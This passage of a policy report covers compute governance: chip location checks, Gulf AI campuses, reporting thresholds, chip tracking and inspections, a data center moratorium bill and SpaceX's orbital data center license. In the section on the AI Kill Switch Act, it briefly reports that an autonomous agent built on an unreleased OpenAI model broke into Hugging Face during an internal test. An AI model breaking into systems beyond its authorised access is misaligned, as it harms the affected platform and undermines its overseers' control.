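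One way to check a chip's location is to measure how quickly it responds to a trusted server. Signals travel through fiber-optic cable at about 200 km per millisecond. A chip that responds to a server in Dubai within 5 milliseconds must be within 500 km, since the signal has to travel both ways. A chip in Shanghai, about 6,400 km away, would take at least 64 milliseconds. The chip also has to sign its response with a secret key, or a smuggler could leave an ordinary computer in Dubai to respond in its place.

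Nvidia has developed optional software that lets customers track their chips, but has opposed any built-in means of disabling chips remotely. A smuggler would have little reason to install optional software. Even mandatory location checks would not reveal who was renting a chip, so they would supplement the remote-access rule, not replace it.

### The campuses in the UAE and Saudi Arabia

In May 2025, the UAE and the United States announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 GW. The Emirati company G42 is building it. OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, whose other partners are Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. Saudi Arabia's counterpart to G42 is Humain, a company backed by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Humain announced in 2025 that it aimed for about 1.9 GW of capacity by 2030.

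In 2025, the United States approved exports of up to 35,000 GB300 chips, or the equivalent, to each company. That many chips would fill about 490 racks and draw roughly 50 MW, or 1% of the planned capacity in Abu Dhabi. The approvals came with "rigorous security and reporting requirements" (quoted in Morgan Lewis, *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects*, 2026), but the government did not publish the detailed terms.

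The two countries' positions have since diverged, as EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026) describes.

| | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Main AI company | G42, with its affiliate Core42 | Humain |
| Approval in 2025 | Up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents | Up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents |
| Position in late 2026 | No license needed for approved users | License needed |
| Main uncertainty | G42's and Core42's approval expires April 6, 2027 | The US can revoke the license |

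A July 2026 BIS rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), lets Emirati government agencies, G42 and Core42 receive advanced chips without a license. The same applies to Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Other companies in the UAE can apply to join the list, and the commerce secretary must consult the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser and decide within 30 days. The 2024 program for data centers also involved the departments of Defense and Energy.

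The July rule's main published condition is that every final user must be on the approved list. The rule does not limit the number of chips or list security measures like those in the 2024 program. It keeps BIS's other restrictions on users and uses in force, including the remote-access rule, which BIS placed among them in November. G42 would therefore still need a license to provide a Chinese company with computing above the threshold.

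G42 and Core42 lose their approval on April 6, 2027, unless BIS extends it. The rule requires them to apply to keep it if they have not "become U.S. companies" by then, but does not define the phrase. It could mean having an American headquarters, an American parent or mostly American shareholders. Emirati officials have indicated that G42 plans to become mostly American-owned, according to the Hindustan Times. June Park, a political economist quoted by EnterpriseAM, thinks Abu Dhabi is more likely to try to keep its status without restructuring. If G42 did become American, the United States would gain jurisdiction over the company itself and would keep it after the chips became obsolete.

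Most of the Abu Dhabi campus does not exist yet. In October 2026, EnterpriseAM described Stargate UAE as still being built. The partners had planned to open the first 200 MW that year. EnterpriseAM also cited an estimate by the property firm JLL that the Middle East had about 1 GW of data center capacity, with another 2.2 GW under construction.

The Gulf sites also face the risk of military attack, which export rules were not designed to address. In March 2026, during the war between Iran and a US-led coalition, strikes hit two Amazon data centers in the UAE. Amazon said in September that it could not restore data that customers had stored only in one of the affected zones. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked another Amazon site, in Bahrain, because it helped American military intelligence.

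### Leverage and public scrutiny

Supporters of chip exports argue that the sales give Washington influence it would not otherwise have. A country that fills its data centers with American chips needs American replacements every few years, and usually American software and operators too. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told EnterpriseAM that the Gulf was deliberately becoming part of "America's global compute footprint". If the United States refused to sell, Gulf governments could turn to Chinese suppliers, and BIS would have no conditions to enforce.

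The UAE's record gives this argument some support. G42 gave up its ties to the Chinese company Huawei while seeking American technology, and a BIS export control officer in the country works with Emirati authorities against smuggling. But depending on one supplier is risky for the Gulf. *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) describes how trouble at Nvidia could complicate the region's plans.

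Critics object that the exports put strategically important computers in states where the public has little say. Residents of Abu Dhabi, for example, cannot vote out the government that approved the campus. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, so the company is unusually close to the officials who might question it. The American conditions are meant mainly to keep chips away from China and other adversaries. They do little about these concerns, and an operator could satisfy all of them while helping its own government surveil its citizens.

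There was little public scrutiny in the United States either. BIS issued the July rule without a public comment period, as export law allows. The department cited the UAE's help in the war against Iran (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). Four days before President Trump's second inauguration, Tahnoon and others had agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, for $500 million. Democrats call the investment a conflict of interest, which the White House denies. Before the November 2026 elections, Democrats said they would investigate if they won control of Congress, and they then won it.

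A defender of the exports could reply that some outside supervision is better than none, and that the UAE would build data centers anyway. That is a good argument for licenses that require detailed reports and inspections, but a weaker one for the July rule, which removed case-by-case review for the users most likely to fill the campus. The April deadline preserves some leverage over G42 and Core42, but the eight American companies face no deadline.

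Washington's leverage also weakens as both sides invest more. Soliman expects a "lock-in effect" between the Gulf and American cloud companies to prevent a complete reversal of policy. The same lock-in means American companies would lose revenue and computing capacity if Washington punished a violation by cutting off chips, so the threat is most credible now, before most of the 5 GW is built.

### Malaysia's permit

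In response to American concerns about smuggling, Malaysia has since July 2025 required a permit under its Strategic Trade Act to export American AI chips from the country or ship them through it. Companies must notify the government at least 30 days before moving the chips. Malaysian customs officers can therefore stop a shipment without waiting for an American agency to act.

A company that wants to send AI servers from Johor to Indonesia may need both a Malaysian permit and a US license, and either government can block the shipment. The Malaysian permit does not cover remote use, because no hardware crosses a border when a Chinese company rents chips in Johor.

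Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centers would also have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Comparing the two figures could expose some smuggling, since the operator of a site that imported 10,000 chips but drew enough power for only 2,000 would have to explain where the rest were. Despite these steps, the United States included Malaysia on its list of countries with a high risk of diversion.

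### Data embassies

A data embassy is a facility where the host country lets another country's law govern the data. Estonia keeps copies of important government databases in a Luxembourg data center, which Luxembourg's officials cannot enter without Estonian approval. Estonia could keep its government running from these copies if an attack destroyed its own servers. Some people in the Gulf have shown interest in data embassies for the same reason since the strikes on Amazon's sites.

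Saudi Arabia wants to host such facilities for others. Its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law for comment in April 2025, with three kinds of hub:

- A **private hub** would be for a foreign government's own use, under that government's law.
- An **extended hub** would belong to a company operating under an agreement between Saudi Arabia and a foreign government, whose law would apply.
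- A **virtual hub** would let a company serve private customers under the law of a foreign state that Saudi Arabia had approved. Saudi courts would help enforce that state's orders about the customers' data.

These arrangements could attract customers who do not trust Saudi courts with their data, but they would also make it harder to know where to complain. For example, a French cloud company might run an extended hub in Riyadh with American chips, under an agreement that applies French law to the data but leaves environmental rules to Saudi Arabia.

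| Breach | Regulator | Court or tribunal |
|---|---|---|
| The company leaks customers' personal data | France's data protection authority | French courts |
| It provides 1,000 H100s to a Chinese AI developer without a license | BIS | A US administrative judge for fines, or a federal court for crimes |
| Its generators exceed pollution limits | Saudi environmental authorities | Saudi courts |

The second breach would be the hardest to investigate. BIS might ask for the customer's contract and usage records, but French law restricts how companies share sensitive commercial information with foreign authorities outside treaty channels. American officials would also need permission to visit a site in Saudi Arabia, and the agreement with France might limit who could enter. BIS could still refuse the company more chips without first proving a violation in a French or Saudi court.

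Jesse Marks, a consultant, told EnterpriseAM that it is "a big ask" for a host to accept sensitive work that it cannot see. Using American chips brings in a third government with its own demands. A customer might choose a data embassy to keep its work secret, but BIS expects the operator to know who its customers are and to show that it has checked them. Before the hub opened, France, Saudi Arabia and the United States would need to agree on which records BIS could see and who could inspect the servers.

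## Oversight of what the computers are used for

The permits a data center needs for land, power and air limit its physical effects and have almost nothing to do with what its computers are used for. Noise limits, emission caps and grid studies would be the same whether the main customer trained a model that recommends videos or one that could attack power plants. The site could switch from one customer to the other without a new permit.

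Bills in Congress also treat data centers and AI models separately. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a bill that would make data centers disclose their emissions, energy use and water use, while separate bills cover the developers of the most advanced models. To learn what the computers are used for, a government needs information from the companies that train models, rent out computers or own the chips.

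### The 2023 reporting duty

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register (2023), required the Commerce Department to collect reports from AI developers and from owners of large computing clusters, groups of linked computers that can work on one job. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defense.

Developers had to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP (arithmetic operations), or more than 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The reports covered training plans, security measures, who held the finished model, and the results of safety tests, including whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Anyone with a cluster capable of 10²⁰ FLOP per second had to report its location and computing power. The reporting rules gave the government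 no power to stop a training run.

An H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at the 16-bit precision common in training, and needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network equipment. The thresholds then work out as follows:

- **Chips in a reportable cluster:** 10²⁰ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 100,000
- **Power:** 100,000 × 1.4 kilowatts = 140 MW
- **Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% utilization:** 10²⁶ ÷ (10²⁰ × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

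Utilization is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses a figure closer to 1.2 kilowatts per chip, which would put the cluster at 120 megawatts.

A developer with 20,000 chips would need about 145 days for the same training run. The developer would have to report the run, but the cluster's owner would not have to report the cluster. The cluster threshold was also ambiguous, because the order did not specify the precision of the operations. An H100 performs about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so 50,000 chips could arguably have reached the threshold.

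President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. In Executive Order 14409, his June 2026 order on advanced AI, he asked developers to let the government examine certain models for up to 30 days before giving other trusted partners access. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the review is voluntary and that its coverage depends on the models' abilities in cyberattack and defense. The order does not require a developer that declines to take part to tell the government about a training run.

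### What efficiency gains do to a threshold

The computing needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls every year as researchers find better training methods. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that it falls about threefold a year, or about 27-fold over three years. At that rate, a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train in late 2023 would take about 3.7 × 10²⁴ in late 2026, far below the reporting threshold.

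By the same paper's figures, chips also do about 1.6 times as much computing per watt each year. A cluster with the capacity of the 140 MW one would need only about 34 MW three years later, below the 50 MW cutoff for New York's pause on permits. With both gains, a developer could train the equivalent of the 2023 model in the same 29 days with about 1.3 MW, or roughly a dozen racks of AI chips. These are average trends and may not hold for every model, but even much slower progress would make a fixed threshold outdated within a few years.

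The largest sites can pass the old threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP increasingly easily. A site with the IT power of Colossus 2 would reach it in just over three days if all its chips were H100s, and sooner with newer chips.

Whether a government should lower or raise the threshold depends on what it is worried about. Companies with the most computing power benefit from better methods too, so they will probably keep building the most capable models. A regulator worried about abilities that no model has had before can therefore focus on the largest training runs and raise the threshold as they grow. But if the danger begins at a fixed level of ability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a pathogen, the threshold has to fall, and it would cover more small companies and universities every year.

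The 2023 order let the Commerce Department update both thresholds without going back to the president. A legislature that writes a threshold into a statute without giving an agency similar power would have to amend the law every time it wanted to change the number.

### Identifying cloud customers

Many AI developers rent their computers, and the cloud provider may be the only other company that knows who is training a model. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed rules that would require American cloud providers to identify their customers. The law firm Blank Rome compares the rules to the "know your customer" checks that banks make.

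The 2023 order set out much of what the rules should contain. Under it, a provider's foreign resellers would have to record each foreign customer's name, address, source of payment, contact details and internet addresses. The provider would also have to tell the department when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Until the department set another test, this covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP on a cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ FLOP per second. The proposal would also let the department restrict certain foreign customers' access to American cloud services. Alan Estevez, then head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in a bureau statement that the rule would help keep foreign hackers from using American cloud infrastructure against the United States.

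AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in an AI policy database, still listed the rule as a proposal in March 2025, and no final version appears to have followed. The duty to report training runs came from the order that Trump revoked. The identity checks rest on an older order, which Trump signed in January 2021, so the Commerce Department could probably revive them without a new law.

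The November 2026 export rule brought back customer checks for the narrower purpose of stopping Chinese companies from renting advanced chips abroad. Exporters must keep records of how foreign data centers check their customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule applies above the equivalent of about 760 H100s, less than a hundredth of the 2023 order's cluster threshold. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule covers remote computing used to train models for Chinese companies, so a middleman cannot avoid it by renting the chips and handing over the finished model.

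The government learns little about other customers from this rule. A British or Brazilian company could train a dangerous model on rented chips in Malaysia without triggering it. The rule also covers only chips outside the United States, so an American provider does not have to report a foreign customer who trains a model in Virginia. The 2024 proposal would have required that report.

Two bills would address the use of chips located in the United States. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS authority over foreign customers' remote use of chips in American data centers. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) notes that the House passed the bill in January 2026 and that it leaves BIS to decide which items and countries to cover. The Cloud Security Act, introduced in June, would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets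 China AI loophole* (2026). Neither bill would by itself create a general duty to report large training runs.

Nvidia has set its own terms. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* reports that the company now requires partners to provide at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese clients and to join its chip-tracking system. Nvidia can enforce these terms by withdrawing a company's partner status, but it answers to its shareholders and has no duty to tell the public what it learns.

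### Laws for AI developers

The main AI safety laws in Europe and the United States apply to the company that develops a model, wherever its computers are.

| Law | Who is covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (strictest rules for general-purpose models) | Developers of models presumed to pose systemic risk, generally those trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the European Commission, test models, reduce serious risks, report incidents |
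| California's SB 53 | Developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, with more duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Large developers of the most advanced models | Undergo an independent audit every year from 2028 |

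The EU law comes closest to regulating the facility, but it too applies to model developers, requiring those with the riskiest models to secure the physical infrastructure behind them. At Abilene, these laws would make OpenAI responsible for the models it trains, but would not require Crusoe, the campus developer, or Oracle, which owns the computers, to report what OpenAI does there.

Regulators therefore cannot check a developer's account against a second source. Suppose a developer reports one training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in three months. If the government also knew that the developer was renting a cluster of 100,000 chips, it could calculate that the run took about 29 days and ask what the chips did for the other two months. They may have been serving customers, but without a report on the cluster, the government would not know to ask. Audits like those in Illinois could partly fill this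 gap if the auditors examine computing records as well as safety documents.

Thresholds based on revenue also don't cover a new company or government laboratory that trains a very large model before it sells anything. Training thresholds do little about how people use a finished model. A company that downloads a model and runs thousands of copies may need a lot of computing power without training anything.

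Federal proposals mostly keep the focus on developers. The FRONTIER Act would cover only those that train models using more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and its sponsors are rewriting it so that it would not override stronger state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft by the AI developer Anthropic that would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model that posed a severe, near-term risk.

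The AI Kill Switch Act would go further and let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down an AI system. It would cover systems that cost more than $100 million to train at American cloud prices and earned an operator at least $500 million in the previous year. At an assumed $2 per hour for an H100, $100 million buys about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilization, a little less than the usual American threshold. If cloud prices fell, developers could train larger models without exceeding $100 million.

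Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill followed an incident in which an autonomous agent built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal test. The agent used a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill covers only systems offered to others and incidents outside structured testing, so it might not apply to a repeat of that breach. A rule based on computing clusters would at least apply before a company released a model, because unreleased models run on the same chips.

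### Inspecting buildings or tracking chips

Governments that want to check developers' reports, or each other's promises, can send inspectors to data centers or track AI chips from the factory. Scher and Thiergart compare these methods for a hypothetical agreement between rival states such as the United States and China. They recommend doing both but expect chip tracking to be more reliable.

Their main reason is that a developer can divide a training run among many sites. Instead of one cluster of 100,000 H100s, a state could use 20 clusters of 5,000. Each would draw about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, which is too little to stand out. By a 2023 estimate, about 500 data centers worldwide had more than 10 MW of capacity, so a state could also hide the chips in existing buildings. Splitting the work would make training less efficient, but a state could easily afford even a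 30% increase in cost.

The 2023 order would not have covered these clusters, because it counted only machines in a "single datacenter" and each of the 20 sites would have had one-twentieth of the threshold capacity. The developer would still have had to report the training run, but one that wanted to hide it would not have done so.

Scher and Thiergart also point out that most data centers are not used mainly for AI, citing a 2024 Goldman Sachs figure that more than 80% of data center power went to other uses. AI's share has probably grown since then, but inspectors who visited every site above 5 MW would still waste much of their time. Some of those sites run classified government networks, which states would be reluctant to open. Fewer than 20 factories make the world's advanced AI chips, so counting chips as they leave the factory is easier than inspecting data centers.

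Chip tracking works less well for chips already sold, since most have no secure way to report their location. Inspectors could start immediately by counting the chips in declared data centers and installing cameras to detect removals.

One way to check how chips are used is to account for every hour of computing. A site with 100,000 H100s has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If an agreement banned training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, a prohibited run would take about 7 million chip-hours at 40% utilization. To rule out such a run, the operator would have to show that more than 90% of its chip-hours went to permitted work. Inspectors could rerun a sample of the jobs to check its records. The required share would have to be higher in practice, because a prohibited run could combine unexplained hours from several sites or months.

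Rerunning jobs could expose trade secrets or military work, so it would require a computing center that both sides trusted. Inspectors could instead look for the sharp swings in power use that training causes, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that this would identify training if a state tried to disguise it.

They consider limits on the connections between chips more promising. Chips exchange huge amounts of data during training, while a group of chips that answers questions needs to exchange little more than text with the outside. Inspectors could let 128 chips communicate quickly with each other but restrict the group's connection to other chips. The group could then run a finished model but not take part efficiently in a large training run. To check the cables, inspectors would need access to the building but not to the developer's code.

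Scher and Thiergart think a focus on data centers may be enough for regulation within one country. Companies are generally less able than states to hide a cluster, and their employees can report them. The United States could therefore learn a lot by requiring the operators of large AI sites to report their chips and main customers, with inspections to check the reports. That would not require new chips or a treaty, though it would miss deliberately scattered clusters.

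### Halting construction until AI safety laws exist

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed restricting data center construction as a way to regulate AI. Their *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centers nationwide. Sanders introduced the Senate version in March 2026, and Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June.

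The halt would continue until Congress passed laws that met a long list of conditions and expressly ended it. The federal government would have to review and approve AI products before release. Workers would have to share in the gains from AI, and government policies would have to prevent job losses. New data centers could not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies, and local communities could reject them.

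The bill would cover any site used to develop or operate AI models "at scale". It would also cover sites above 20 MW with high-powered racks or liquid cooling, whether or not they run AI. A large supercomputer for weather forecasting could meet the second definition.

Supporters of the halt can argue that data centers are large, expensive and hard to hide, so inspectors would not need new methods for monitoring computation to enforce a ban on building them. AI companies would also have a strong reason to help pass safety laws, because they could not expand until Congress acted. In his office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Sanders argued that Congress was far behind in understanding the AI revolution and its effects.

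But the bill would leave existing data centers running. The United States has the equivalent of about 12 million H100s, based on Stanford HAI's estimate of the world's computing power and Epoch AI's estimate of the American share. If all of them were used for training at 40% utilization, they could perform 10²⁶ FLOP about every six hours. Developers could also keep improving their methods. If efficiency tripled each year, the rate Scher and Thiergart cite, then after a two-year halt the same chips could do work that would have required nine times as many before it. A halt would still slow the growth of the largest training runs, but it would not prevent a company from training a dangerous model on computers it already has.

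Developers might also build abroad, as some did in Johor after Singapore stopped accepting projects. The bill tries to prevent this by banning exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws. Few if any countries both require government approval of AI products and guarantee workers a share of the gains, so the ban would cover nearly every country at first. American allies would lose access to chips, while China could continue building with its own.

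Another objection is that the conditions are too broad. Legislators who agreed on safety tests for AI models might still disagree about sharing wealth or protecting jobs, and the halt would continue until they settled every issue. Daly (2026), in *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, reported that the bill was unlikely to advance in either chamber. Democrats have since won control of Congress, but President Trump could veto the bill.

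Building permits are also poorly suited to overseeing AI. An official who approves a data center in 2026 cannot know what models its customers will train in 2029, and a county planning board has no staff who could assess them. The moratorium bill would let the Energy Department inspect sites and demand documents, but the quarterly reports it requires would cover water, power, pollution, noise, jobs and finances, and would not have to describe the models or the size of training runs.

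A condition that still applies after construction, like the model evaluations in the federal leases that Biden planned, would fit the problem better. Those leases would also have given the government access to the models for national security purposes, according to PolicyRisk's *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*. The government could have set new terms when it renewed a lease. But the terms would have applied only on federal land, so a developer that disliked them could have built on private land.

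## How orbital data centers are licensed and when they could matter

A company that puts its computers in orbit needs no zoning vote, water permit or grid connection for them. In the United States, the two main approvals it needs are a satellite license from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio, and a launch license from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). On November 25, 2026, the FCC authorized SpaceX, the rocket company that owns xAI, to operate up to one million computing satellites, which SpaceX calls Starmind. About 17,000 satellites of any kind are now in orbit. SpaceX has permission for far too few launches to build Starmind at that size, and the economic case depends on launches becoming much cheaper.

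### SpaceX's application

SpaceX filed its application for orbital data centers with the FCC on January 30, 2026, and the FCC accepted it for review five days later. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) describes satellites at altitudes of 500 to 2,000 km. Some would follow sun-synchronous orbits, which pass near the poles and can keep a satellite in almost constant sunlight. The satellites would exchange data by laser with each other and Starlink internet satellites, which would relay it to the ground. The data center satellites would use radio only for tracking and control.

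Each satellite would be up to 75 meters across, with solar panels producing up to 250 kW and 110 square meters of radiators, according to New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*. A satellite in a vacuum can lose heat only by radiating it as infrared light. A flat panel that radiates from both sides gives off

P = 2AεσT⁴

where A is the panel's area, ε is how well its surface radiates (about 0.9 for a good coating), σ is a physical constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸) and T is the temperature in kelvins. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), a cost study by a research group, puts the practical limit for the coolant at 40 to 60°C. At those temperatures, 110 square meters would release about 110 to 140 kW, ignoring heat absorbed from the Sun and Earth. A satellite could therefore run about 125 kW of equipment continuously, or roughly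 one rack of AI chips. SpaceX would need about 10,000 satellites to match the IT power of Colossus 2.

SpaceX asked the FCC to waive several rules meant to stop companies from reserving frequencies they never use. It asked to skip the processing round, in which the FCC considers rival applications for the same frequencies together. It also asked to be exempt from deployment deadlines and from posting a bond, which a company forfeits if it fails to deploy. A fourth waiver would have let it leave out some details of its radio channels and orbits.

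Amazon's satellite unit, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society petitioned the FCC to deny the application. Amazon, which is building a rival to Starlink, called the plan "an exercise in publicity and messaging" and estimated that launching a million satellites would take more than 220 years, as Crisolago reports in *Amazon tried to kill Musk's plan for 1 million AI satellites*. Amazon also warned that every other operator in low orbit would have to plan around satellites that might never exist. In March, eight months before the FCC ruled on the petition, FCC Chairman Brendan Carr publicly told Amazon to worry about its own launches instead.

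### The terms of the license

In order DA 26-1273, issued 299 days after SpaceX applied for an orbital data center constellation, the FCC's Space Bureau granted part of the application and denied all three petitions. The order covers six bands of orbits between 500 and 1,002 km. SpaceX may use two radio frequency ranges for backup and emergency control, but must stop any transmission that causes harmful interference, according to CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX's Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*.

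The FCC accepted SpaceX's debris plan only for satellites below 600 km. Two of the six orbital bands are that low, and the other four start at 686 km or higher (GeekRadar, *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit*, 2026). Nearly all the planned satellites would be in the higher bands (Canales, *Starmind*, 2026). SpaceX must file a final debris plan as part of a license modification before it deploys any there.

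Traces of air at 500 km pull a dead satellite down within years, while one at 1,000 km can stay up for centuries. The FCC normally requires operators to bring satellites down within five years of the end of their mission. SpaceX wants to move some of its higher satellites into disposal orbits around Earth or the Sun instead, and the FCC put off deciding whether to allow this. In January 2026, the FCC had similarly approved 7,500 more Starlink satellites but deferred a decision on 14,988 meant for orbits above 600 km (SatNews, 2026).

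SpaceX did not get its exemption from deployment deadlines. The power figures below assume 125 kW per satellite.

| Deadline | Satellites in operation | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|
| November 25, 2033 | 1 | 125 kW |
| November 25, 2035 | 100,000 | 12.5 GW |
| November 25, 2038 | 500,000 | 62.5 GW |
| November 25, 2040 | 1,000,000 | 125 GW |

The full constellation would have more power than the 98.6 GW of data centers that companies plan to build at 241 sites in Texas. Each Texas site needs its own permits, but SpaceX can keep launching under one license as long as it meets the conditions.

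Missing a deadline would invalidate the authorization, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan* (2026). But the first deadline is lenient, since SpaceX has seven years to get one satellite working. Outlook Business' *FCC Clears 7,500 more Starlink Gen2 Satellites* reports that for the second generation of Starlink, which the FCC licensed in 2022, SpaceX must have half the satellites in operation by December 2028 and the rest by December 2031. If Starmind also had six years to reach the halfway mark, SpaceX would need 500,000 satellites in operation by late 2032, a year before its first one is actually due.

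The FCC also overhauled its satellite licensing rules in 2026 to process applications faster. Canales notes that the new rules require no bond for systems licensed outside a processing round, so SpaceX did not have to post one. The old bond was at most $5 million, too little to influence a company of SpaceX's size.

The FCC does not always enforce its deadlines strictly. Amazon was supposed to have 1,616 internet satellites in orbit by July 30, 2026. The FCC waived that deadline but took away Amazon's priority in using its frequencies until March 2028 (Stan, 2026, *FCC gives Amazon Leo more time on satellite deployment*). The same penalty would hardly affect Starmind, which already has to accept interference from other users.

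Twice a year, SpaceX must report how many Starmind satellites are in orbit, how many have reentered the atmosphere and how often operators acted to avoid a close approach. These reports will give the FCC evidence about collision risk before most of the constellation exists, but the evidence will be useful only if the FCC is willing to act on it.

### Pollution, debris and the night sky

When the FCC approved Starmind, it ruled that pollution from rocket launches was outside its remit. It called concerns about satellites burning up in the atmosphere "speculative and not supported in the record", as Daily Sabah's *SpaceX's Starmind* reports. It also held that its rules largely don't cover optical astronomy, and declined to judge whether orbital data centers would make money.

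Researchers at University College London estimate that a million satellites could raise emissions from launches and reentries to between 70 and 150 times current levels, which could affect the ozone layer, climate and air quality. They say SpaceX's filing lacked the information needed to assess these risks fully. The FCC could have asked for that information before deciding that the harm was speculative.

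SpaceX says its satellites will burn up completely. That would protect people on the ground from falling debris but leave the metal in the upper atmosphere. If the satellites last five years, as Starlink's do, about 550 would burn up every day once the constellation was complete.

Collisions are another risk. Hugh Lewis, a professor at the University of Birmingham, told Daily Sabah that a failure rate of even 1% could leave thousands of dead satellites in orbit each year. With 200,000 satellites reaching the end of their lives annually, 1% would be 2,000. SpaceX plans to test satellites at low altitudes before raising them and to steer them away from collisions. Testing would catch early failures, but not satellites that fail years later at 1,000 km.

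Forethought is less worried about collisions with debris, because Starlink has had no confirmed failures from debris strikes in about 27,000 satellite-years. However, most Starlink satellites fly below 600 km, where dead ones soon fall out of orbit, so their record is weaker evidence about Starmind's higher orbits.

The American Astronomical Society expects Starmind's satellites to look brighter than Starlink's because they are larger, and to stay visible for more of the night because many would orbit higher. Heat from the computers could also interfere with infrared telescopes. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Plan for 1 Million Satellites Could Waste Taxpayer Dollars* (2026) reports that astronomers credit SpaceX with changing Starlink's design to reduce its effects. But they object that the Starmind license does not formally require coordination. The FCC accepted SpaceX's commitment to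 work with the National Science Foundation, which funds many American observatories.

The FCC had made a similar distinction in July 2026, when it licensed a satellite that will use a giant mirror to reflect sunlight onto Earth. The agency called the mirror's possible harms "unrelated" to its role in authorizing radio frequencies, as Lawler and Boley (2026) report in *The U.S. just approved a giant space mirror*. This reasoning fits poorly with the FCC's debris rules, since debris has little to do with radio either. The FCC could reply that it has a long-standing debris policy but no expertise in atmospheric chemistry. If so, another agency would have to study the atmospheric effects.

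### Licensing without an environmental review

In 2025, the FCC proposed excluding operations in space from environmental review under NEPA, arguing that their effects occur outside the United States. SpaceX and Amazon supported an exemption. Seventeen state attorneys general and the American Astronomical Society opposed it. The society pointed out that debris can land on American soil and that launches and reentries can leave metal vapor in the atmosphere, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Satellite Operators Urge FCC to Exempt Them From NEPA Review* (2025).

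In July 2026, Earthjustice petitioned the FCC on behalf of environmental and scientific groups to pause all applications for orbital data centers. Morgan Lewis' *Orbital Data Centers Could Put National Environmental Policy Act to the Test* (2026) explains that the groups wanted a programmatic review, a single study of the applications' combined effects. Such a study could consider Starmind together with projects from companies like Starcloud, a startup that has applied for up to 88,000 satellites. It would resemble the statewide study New York is preparing for data centers on the ground.

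The FCC voted in the autumn to exempt satellite licensing from environmental review, and it licensed Starmind without one. Jan Hasselman, a lawyer at Earthjustice, argues that the law requires the FCC to consider all the risks, as Conley (2026) reports in *Environmental Advocates, Astronomers Denounce FCC Approval*. Because the Space Bureau's staff issued the order, opponents generally have to ask the commissioners to review it before suing. Even a successful NEPA lawsuit might not stop SpaceX, because if the permitting law of December 2026 applies to the license, the license would stay valid while the FCC corrected its review.

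The FAA has more direct control over the pace of construction because it licenses launches and reentries. Environmental reviews of Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, have assumed a maximum number of launches a year at each site. These maximums currently total about 145 launches a year, with 25 from Texas and 120 from two sites in Florida.

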